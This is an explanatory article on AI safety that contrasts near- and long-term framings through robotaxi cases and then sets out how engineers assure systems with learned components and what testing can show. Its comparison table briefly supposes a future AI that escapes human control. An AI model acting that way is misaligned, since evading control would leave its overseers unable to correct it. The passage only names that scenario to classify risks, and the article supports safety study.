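# Near-term and long-term AI safety priorities: making systems with AI components safe, and preparing states and societies for disruption

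## Two kinds of AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It involves two different tasks. Engineers try to show that a product containing AI, such as a driverless taxi or an aircraft, is acceptably safe. Other researchers, many of them social scientists, try to understand how the spread of AI could disrupt states and societies over years, even if every product works as intended. People often call these tasks "near-term" and "long-term" AI safety, though the labels describe them poorly.

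Self-driving taxis raise both problems. Alphabet's Waymo had about 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 cities by September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025 (Rogelberg 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*).

### The robotaxi as a machine

A robotaxi may hit someone. On 6 November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, and the company had issued a software recall in December 2025 to correct this. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. The regulator is therefore investigating whether the fix worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo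 robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, but the cars had created a hazard, which is a state of a system that leads to harm when conditions around it are bad. A car rolling past a school bus is in a hazardous state, and harm occurs if a child steps out.

The software a robotaxi uses to detect pedestrians is an AI component, meaning that it learned its behaviour from data and is part of a larger system. Such components can fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around them, as Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*. But a system can also fail when its components do roughly what their designers wanted. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a power cut in December 2025 hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way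 stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and so many did so at once that the requests piled up and the answers came late. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to resolve if the operator handles each car independently.

System-level safety means the safety of the whole arrangement of AI components, other hardware and software, people and procedures, in the setting where they work together. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually set out the result in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The evidence can be mixed. Rogelberg cites a July study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's vehicles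 are involved in crashes less often than cars with human drivers. Vehicles with a good average record can still have a serious fault around school buses, and assurance has to deal with both.

### The robotaxi as a change in society

None of this work addresses the effects on people who drive for a living. A disruptive effect is a large change, caused by the spread of AI, in how a state or society works, such as who holds power or how people earn their income. It is still unclear whether robotaxis are having such an effect on drivers. Quartz's *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy* reported that trips per hour fell by 5.3% in the last quarter of 2025 in five metropolitan areas with robotaxis, according to Gridwise, a firm that tracks drivers' earnings. Yet Gridwise's later *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* shows San Francisco drivers earning 16% more per quarter in mid-2026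 than two years before, while the platforms' median cut of the fare fell from 19.0% to 10.2%. Gridwise adds that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors in those markets. In Atlanta, a drivers' union wants a fund for displaced workers and has suggested caps on robotaxi fleets, but Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that the union has only anecdotes and screenshots to show that incomes fell, and that costs such as fuel and insurance may have contributed.

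Growing robotaxi fleets may also bring cities more congestion and longer waits, according to a study described in Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted unanimously to ask California's leaders to let cities decide whether to allow the fleets.

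One proposal in Minneapolis tried to address both safety and job loss. Four councillors drafted an ordinance requiring every autonomous vehicle to carry a licensed driver who could reach the brake and steering and was paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo called it a de facto ban. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and in October 2026 the council failed to override the veto, as FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported. A better crash record could have settled an argument about crashes alone, but it would not reassure drivers worried about their jobs, since safer robotaxis are likely to spread sooner.

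### Accidents, misuse and structure

The usual categories of AI risk leave out harms such as job loss. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how analysts at the time sorted harms into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended, and the typical case is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. But a technology can also pose structural risks, in which it does damage by changing the incentives and relations between people or states.

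Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War to illustrate structural risk. On one reading, Europe's railway timetables were so tightly interlocked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped push states with mostly defensive aims into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if they did contribute, they did so while working as intended. To identify structural causes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would change if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer may prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal may prevent a misuse. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. Similarly, after an avalanche, it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

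Work on disruptive effects mostly concerns structural risk, because these effects can occur without accidents or misuse. For example, a fleet of robotaxis can take a driver's customers without any car malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name labour displacement as a structural effect, along with monopoly, the erosion of privacy and new strains on nuclear deterrence. Disruptive effects and structural risk overlap only partly, because misuse can also disrupt a society and accidents can have structural causes.

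Uber's fatal crash in early 2018 shows how incentives can affect the safety of AI systems. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Different incentives would have helped prevent the crash, and better engineering might have too.

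Cases like this led Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, to treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. Nobody can therefore say what share of AI risk is structural, and a funder cannot split a budget by that share. The funder can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk compared with, say, a better brake. Readers of the post objected that even "accident" is too kind a word for what happened at Uber, and one cited the law's finer scale, from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. A discussion under another forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future), also placed negligence between accident and misuse.

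### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Nothing in these definitions depends on dates. Drivers may be losing trips to robotaxis now, while an engineer may be working today on the assurance of an aircraft that will not fly for fifteen years. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide this, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that they run at least four questions together:

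- Capabilities: does the work deal with the AI of today or with much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further ahead?
- Certainty: are the problems well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work take in harms of every size, or mainly very large ones?

Each is a matter of degree. Authors had switched between them without saying so, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise, as those society is "grappling with" today, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Four examples show how much the answers can differ.

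| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | Today's | Immediate | Well documented | One or a few people |
| Courts use sentencing software with a racial bias | Today's | Could last for generations | Bias documented, lasting effect uncertain | Large groups |
| A very advanced AI runs a power grid and cuts off a town because a sensor reports Fahrenheit where the software expects Celsius | Far beyond today's | Over in hours | Familiar fault, speculative system | One town |
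| An AI far beyond human ability escapes human control | Far beyond today's | Permanent | Speculative | Possibly everyone |

Only the school bus and the escaped AI fit the usual labels. The sentencing software is an ordinary product today, but its worst effect may be inequality that becomes entrenched over decades, and better testing before release would catch only part of that. The grid failure is set in the distant future, but it would still be a routine problem for a safety engineer. The capabilities scale also shifts over time. AI that writes working software on request would have been near the far end in 2020 but is an everyday product in 2026.

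Most of Prunkl and Whittlestone's own work is on the medium- and long-term effects of present or soon-to-come AI, such as the sentencing software. They said researchers had neglected this area because it fell between the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They treat certainty and extremity mainly as motives. Some people choose problems they can study with confidence, while others choose problems that could be enormous, and these aims conflict. The motives depend on moral beliefs, such as whether people owe more to the living than to future generations, and on factual beliefs, such as how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare.

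Confusing these questions has led people to rebut claims their opponents did not make. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the disagreement as being about whether work on the danger was already important and feasible.

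### How the field split

That quarrel was part of a longer one between two factions. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "futurists", who think attention should go to radically transformative AI, and "presentists", who think it should go to existing and near-term AI. The futurists go back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When the early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability.

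Advances in machine learning and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* renewed attention to the futurists and provoked a backlash. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called their fears a distraction from the discrimination already built into software. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum found it ironic that the same principle, that all lives count equally, leads one side to fight racial bias now and the other to put future generations first, because so many more people may live then.

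Baum proposed that everyone who wants AI to benefit society should unite against those who build it for its intellectual interest. Members of this group would still disagree, as Baum conceded, about which effects on society deserve attention, so uniting them would not settle how to divide funding. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a more practical case for contact between the two sides. They argued that research directions, policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens much later, and that people working on present problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those working on long-term ones.

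A group called AI Safety Landscape tried to map both kinds of work together. *AI Safety Landscape*, by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, lists members from the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the French atomic energy commission and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its concern with extreme risks, among other employers. The group wanted to agree on a vocabulary and a list of subfields, and it treated AI safety as a domain that extends the older discipline of safety engineering. At a workshop in February 2020, members debated whether to include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more. The argument for including it was that many AGI problems have counterparts in present systems, since it is already hard to explain a model's decisions or to make its goals match people's values. The argument against was that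 AGI was hypothetical, and that some of its problems would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, which made them less relevant to working engineers and regulators. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Safety Landscape*, a two-page paper for a conference on dependable computing, included both kinds of work, with a subtitle that runs from "short-term specific system engineering" to "long-term artificial general intelligence".

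### What counts as AI safety

Researchers still dispute what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the widest definition, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and economic harm then belongs to the field as fully as work on terrorism or runaway AI. They contrast this with two narrower definitions they find in practice. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

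Their first argument is that "social" and "catastrophic" harms can have the same explanation. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained, so separating the two kinds of harm would divide a single problem. A field limited to engineering would also exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power. However, engineering and work on existential risk overlap more than this suggests. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies hazard analysis and other systems safety tools to existential risk.

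Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue, less convincingly, that the wide definition would reduce harm more. They imagine three research communities that rank projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. One considers every project, one considers only catastrophic risks, and one considers only engineering work. This setup almost guarantees that the unrestricted community prevents the most harm. Real funders cannot rank projects so well, and a specialised institute may do better work than one that covers everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry that catastrophic risks would lose out by saying that such work would keep its priority wherever that was justified. They want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

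Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* responds to two other objections to a broad field. Some critics say that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence. The article argues that aircraft inspection grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures, though it acknowledges that AI poses fundamentally different challenges. The difference matters because the feared AI disaster might allow no second attempt, whereas aviation could survive its early crashes. Other critics say that talk of extinction is useful because it attracts attention and funding. The article argues that such talk does harm once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

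Even the wide definition of AI safety leaves out some questions of power and legitimacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the private concentration of power among the topics of AI safety, but they also say that such questions do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. San Diego's council was asking a question of this kind, since a city can want a say over driverless cars without first showing that they have harmed anyone.

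## How a system with an AI component is argued to be safe

Engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification. A pedestrian detector has no such specification, because it learns its rule from labelled pictures and nobody has written that rule down. Engineers therefore have to build confidence in other ways, and they combine the results in a safety case. A safety case is usually defined as holding only "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for taxi rides in a dry, flat city gives no assurance about driving on icy hills.

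Two methods from the University of York cover most of the work of arguing that a system with an AI component is safe. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages for a whole autonomous system, from the first concept to the requirements for its subsystems. For subsystems that contain machine learning, engineers use the six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Engineers apply both methods alongside development, and may have to return to an early stage because of something they discover in a late one.

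### Safety belongs to the whole system

SACE and AMLAS both consider the system first and then the component. The engineer Nancy Leveson has made the best-known argument for that order. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains her view that safety is a property of the whole system, and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A fallible detector may do no harm in a shuttle that moves at walking pace and has a dependable emergency brake. Conversely, Waymo's cars did roughly what their designers intended during San Francisco's power cut, but some still blocked others.

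One of Dobbe's examples is a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, drove into a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's control system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so, and that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The crash might have been prevented by a better vision system, a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, or a check that kept them attentive.

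Leveson's theory includes a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (which may be a program, a person or an institution) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. For each control action, the analysts ask how it could become unsafe, then look for the causes.

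A car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or brake when nobody is in the way and a lorry is close behind. It may also brake too late, or release the brake before the pedestrian is clear. Leveson argues that such errors often arise when the controller's model of the process does not match the process. The cause may lie far from the brake. An STPA diagram of Uber's 2018 crash, for instance, could include the company's managers as well as the disabled brake.

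The theory can also be applied outside engineering, because institutions count as controllers. Dobbe applies it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, with the help of a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The authorities' model of the process left out the harm a false accusation could do to a family, so they had no safeguard against it.

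Component reliability still matters under Leveson's claim, because nobody can work out whether a car brakes often enough without knowing how often its detector fails. But that failure rate means little until someone has described the rest of the system.

### Describing the operating domain and finding hazards

Engineers following SACE begin by defining what the system will do on its own and where. The operating domain includes road types, weather, speeds and other road users. Choosing the level of detail takes judgement, because broad categories can hide hazards, while each added distinction multiplies the combinations that engineers have to analyse. The category "walls" is too broad for an office robot, since its laser scanner may miss a translucent one. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs finer categories than "people", because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.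 An analysis could miss the hazard behind the Waymo inquiry if its domain included buses but not extended stop arms.

The team next writes scenarios, such as a car and a pedestrian approaching the same crossing. SACE's guidance states that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. Expert review, simulation and records from vehicles in use can reduce the number of overlooked scenarios, but cannot prove that none remain.

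Engineers look for dangerous scenarios by breaking each scenario into steps and identifying the points where the system makes a choice. They then consider each combination of the true state of the world, the state the software has registered, and the available choices. At a British roundabout, for example, a self-driving car can enter or wait. If it enters while a cyclist is coming from the right, the cyclist may die, whether the software missed the cyclist or registered one and chose badly. If the software registers a cyclist who is not there and the car stops abruptly, the vehicle behind may hit it. Making the car brake more readily therefore reduces the risk to cyclists but increases the risk of a collision from behind.

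### Setting requirements for the system

Before engineers can turn hazards into requirements, someone must decide how safe the system must be. SACE takes that decision as given, since it involves law and ethics as well as engineering. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk, because a car could be safer than the average driver overall but more dangerous to cyclists. Some people therefore propose judging performance in each scenario separately.

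The first requirements concern the vehicle's visible behaviour, for example that it must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Engineers then divide each requirement into smaller ones for the subsystems and their parts, and argue at every step that the smaller requirements together preserve the intent of the larger one.

A design can also introduce new ways to fail, so the team examines each level again. For a perception component, engineers work through prompts such as "more" (several objects reported where there is one), "less" and "part of". The prompt "erroneous but credible" covers wrong outputs that look plausible. For example, reporting a pedestrian one metre from their true position may not trigger an alarm, though a much larger error might.

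### From the vehicle to the detector

The next step uses AMLAS, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a component that detects stop signs. The engineers first set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparing with a careful human driver, and estimate how many signs the car will pass. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the car's decision software has several chances to register it. They also consider how far away the car must detect a sign to stop comfortably.

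The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one, report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These illustrative figures make sense only when considered with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software must wait until a sign is detected in several frames. This works well against random errors but does little about errors that persist across frames, such as when a branch hides a sign or a poster resembles one from every angle.

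The team translates the requirements into a machine-learning measure, because developers do not train a detector directly on metres and miles. In the example, the detector needs a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed objects, false detections and how closely the predicted boxes overlap the real ones. It must reach this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for obscured or damaged signs.

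A single score can hide important differences. Hawkins and colleagues note in the AMLAS guidance that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. Well-placed boxes elsewhere could also offset missed signs in a detector's score. The team therefore has to show that a detector with the required score meets all three requirements. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise safety metrics among the questions that AMLAS leaves open.

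### Evidence from data, training and tests

The training data stand in for the missing specification, and AMLAS has four criteria for them.

- **Relevance:** the data should match the place of use. In the stop-sign example the pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have.
- **Completeness:** the data should cover the conditions in the operating domain. The example has six factors, from rain to damage, which give 1,728 combinations before anyone rules out the impossible ones. The team finds too few pictures of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
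- **Accuracy:** the labels should be right. In one medical study cited in the AMLAS guidance, a model's errors fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication rather than by majority vote.
- **Balance:** the data should contain enough of each kind of case. DeepMind trained a model for detecting acute kidney failure on records that were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it on women too.

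During training, developers log each design decision and the reason for it. If several candidate models meet the requirements, the team chooses between them by weighing missed signs against detections of signs that aren't there. People independent of the developers test the chosen model on pictures the developers have never used. These pictures should include an unusually large share of hard cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

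For some models, engineers can supplement the tests with mathematical proof. Using a mathematical model of fog, they can prove that fog below a certain density will not change the output for any picture in the test set. If the car will be driven only in fog thinner than that, the proof supports the safety case. But it covers only those pictures, and the techniques do not yet scale to many of the large neural networks used in industry.

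The final stage covers installation. Engineers often compress a model to fit the vehicle's computer, which can make it less accurate, so they repeat the tests on that computer.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to a tool that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. These applications are evidence that teams can follow the method, but they do not show whether it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" so far.

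### An illustrative failure budget

The next example uses made-up numbers to show how a requirement for a whole car limits the failures of its parts. A car meets a pedestrian it must brake for 0.1 times an hour, or once every ten hours. The target is at most one missed braking in ten million hours. Over that time the car has

10,000,000 hours × 0.1 encounters per hour = 1,000,000 encounters,

so it may fail in at most one encounter per million.

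The car's pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 10,000. On its own it would miss 100 people in a million encounters, a hundred times too many. The car also has an independent backup, perhaps a simple radar brake, which catches 99% of the detector's misses. The combined failure rate is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,

which meets the target with no margin.

Now suppose 10% of the detector's misses happen in conditions that also defeat the backup. Of the 100 misses, 10 get past both. The backup catches 99% of the other 90, which leaves 0.9. The total is 10.9, or about 11 times the target.

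| Arrangement | Missed brakings per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | 100 |
| Detector with independent backup | 1 |
| Same, but 10% of misses defeat both | 10.9 |
| Same, with a backup that catches all other misses | 10 |

As the last row shows, improving the backup on the other 90 misses achieves almost nothing. To meet the target, the team would have to remove the shared causes or make the detector about eleven times better. If the detector stays the same, shared causes can account for at most 1% of misses, and at 1% the backup would have to catch every other miss.

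Shared causes of failure are common. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen can fail together, and so can two detectors trained on the same pictures. A human backup can also fail for the same reason as the software. At Williston, by Tesla's account, neither the software nor the driver detected the white trailer against the bright sky. Drivers also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. Having a person there therefore does not by itself justify assuming a 99% catch rate.

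Safety engineers know from older technology that a shared cause can make two components fail together, and SACE assumes that they search for such causes at every level of the design. Under AMLAS, a backup without machine learning may justify less strict requirements for the detector, but how much less strict should depend on evidence that the two fail independently. If either device can trigger the brake, the backup also adds its own false alarms to the detector's, and each one risks a rear-end collision.

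### Unfamiliar inputs and fallbacks

A safety case for one operating domain no longer applies when the system leaves that domain. Engineers therefore add monitors, some of which, called out-of-distribution detectors, check for inputs unlike the model's training data. A typical detector scores each input by how unusual it is, or by how uncertain the model seems, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

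*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three reasons a traffic-sign reader built for Europe might fail on a sign. The sign may be outside the reader's operating domain, as a Chinese sign would be. It may be a European sign so rare that the reader saw too few pictures of it to learn it. Or it may be a European sign that the reader failed to learn because of how developers trained the system. Checking the car's location and the weather would not detect either of the last two problems.

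An unusualness score can also miss errors. The badly learned sign may not look unusual if the training pictures contained it. A car diverted from a motorway onto a minor road may also receive ordinary pictures, although its safety case covers only motorways. Some unusual inputs are harmless, so lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more needless alarms. If the monitor uses the same camera or the same learned features as the detector, both may fail together, as in the failure budget.

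Engineers can monitor the edge of the operating domain more directly, though rarely with precision. One car in the SACE guidance of Hawkins and colleagues cannot measure rainfall exactly, so it treats the fastest wiper setting as a sign that the rain is too heavy. A drone able to fly in winds of 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its limit, because sensors are noisy and slow. Some edges are also vague. For example, a farm robot approved for rain but not for snow has to cope with sleet, which falls between the two.

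An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do next. It can often keep operating within tighter limits. A passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail can still use its short-range ones to take people to a safe place at low speed. Stopping or handing over control is not always safe. A drone blown out to sea should not simply land, and a ship's crew may be unprepared if the ship returns control to them in a wide channel.

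Fallbacks can also run short when many systems need them at once, as Waymo found in the San Francisco power cut. SACE might not have revealed this, because it deals with one autonomous system at a time. A company that runs thousands of cars also needs to analyse the fleet as a whole and the people who support it.

### Writing the safety case and attacking it

The safety case connects all this evidence to a claim. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom, with assumptions and context alongside. For the illustrative car, the main claim might be that it fails to brake when it should no more than once in ten million hours within its operating domain. The narrower claims would cover the detector's miss rate, the backup's catch rate and the independence of the two.

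A safety case for a system with an AI component can require substantial documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 safety case for an emergency brake with a learned pedestrian detector, follows the AMLAS method, which produces 34 items of evidence for one component.

Leveson objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) records this criticism and three others: that engineers have little guidance on how to build a good argument, that the approach depends on the regulator's culture, and that safety cases express uncertainty poorly.

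Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to such problems. As Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, users of Assurance 2.0 search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. They record each defeater in the safety case, then either refute it with evidence, change the design, or openly accept the remaining risk.

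In the braking example, someone might write the objection "heavy spray blinds both the camera and the radar" next to the claim of independence. The team would then have to test the car in spray. If the radar also failed in a tenth of the cases the detector missed, the safety case would rightly fail. A conventional safety case might have cited separate tests of each device without addressing whether both could fail together.

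Assurance 2.0 aims for confidence that no credible new information would overturn, which is an ideal because nobody knows what information will turn up. Chen and colleagues, who include an employee of the self-driving company Wayve, acknowledge that users still struggle with confirmation bias and leftover doubts. They propose templates that take a team through every phase of development and prompt it to consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Completing the templates can expose gaps, but it does not prove that a team has thought of every danger.

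The reply to Leveson is good but partial, because a team can choose weak defeaters as easily as it can choose favourable evidence, especially if a launch date is near. Independent reviewers with the power to delay the launch would reduce the temptation to choose weak ones. STPA can also help, since its analysts start by asking how each action could go wrong, and reviewers can use their answers as defeaters.

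### Keeping the case current

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but vehicles, software and streets keep changing, so AMLAS includes two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component during use and can trigger a fallback within moments. In offline monitoring, which is slower, people check whether the original requirements still fit. After one AI tool for prostate cancer diagnosis entered clinical use, staff found that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The team had not foreseen this hazard and had to reopen its analysis.

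A safety case should also cover software updates. After Waymo's school-bus recall, a sound safety case would have included the claim that the fix works and evidence from the road to support it. Later reports of cars passing stopped school buses would be evidence against that claim, and the company should also ask why its earlier tests missed the fault.

Some updates change how a vehicle is controlled. Researchers are building driving systems that accept spoken or written instructions, so a passenger could tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two new safety case templates for such systems. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that ignored every instruction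 would satisfy the first template but be useless. The paper demonstrates the templates in a driving simulator, so the results support the form of the argument more than the safety of any real car.

### The state of technical standards

SACE and AMLAS are guidance from a university. Formal standards for AI components are arriving more slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, comes from the two main international bodies for technical standards. It is a technical report, which informs engineers without setting requirements, and it covers three uses of AI:

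- AI carries out a safety function, as when a learned pedestrian detector triggers an emergency brake.
- A safety function without AI protects people from equipment that AI controls, as when a simple radar brake guards a car with an AI driver.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to write the code for the brake.

An arrangement of the second kind can make the safety case much easier, because the case then depends mostly on technology that engineers already know how to assure. This is true only as long as the guard can detect the danger by itself.

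The same bodies are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same title. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked applications, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Carmakers have more standards to work with. Chen and colleagues describe ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds a process for AI in road vehicles that includes data quality and monitoring in use, and ISO/TS 5083 brings the requirements together for automated driving. But Chen and colleagues think standards alone cannot yet justify a car in which a single AI system turns sensor data into driving.

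The main standard in aviation, ED-324, is still a draft, according to *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, a working group's page at the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. It will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning, and its target publication date is 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, should follow by the end of June 2027. Until formal rules exist, manufacturers can prepare for approval with the *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. This guidance covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA does not yet regard it as definitive.

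## What tests and operating records can show

The most direct way to support a claim such as "the car fails to brake at most once in ten million hours" is to run the car and count its failures. This works well for common failures, but rarer ones require more running, and no test programme could be long enough for the rarest.

### The limit on failure-free testing

A car that has driven n miles without a fatal crash may still have a fatal crash rate above zero, because a car with a low rate will often drive that far without one by chance. The record can only rule out rates at which n miles without a fatal crash would be very unlikely.

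If failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Statisticians commonly reject a value of λ if it gives the observed result a probability below 5%. The highest value that survives satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.00.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

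For the example car, with a target of one missed braking in ten million hours, the rule requires 30 million hours of driving without a miss. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving day and night would need about ten months to drive that long.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the RAND Corporation, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3.00 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

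Aviation sets much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may fail at most once in a billion hours. Confirming that rate by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, and running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli argued that combining several less reliable programs does not avoid the problem, because confirming by experiment that they fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system.

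### How a failure or an update changes the bound

After one failure, the bound has to allow for the probability of seeing either no failures or one:

e^(−λn) × (1 + λn) = 0.05, so λn ≈ 4.74.

One failure therefore raises the upper bound from 3.00/n to 4.74/n, an increase of 58%. A fleet that had one fatal crash in its first 275 million miles would have to drive 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to support the same claim.

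The formula applies only to a system that does not change. After a software update, the count of failure-free miles therefore starts again for any behaviour the update might affect, even if nothing has gone wrong.

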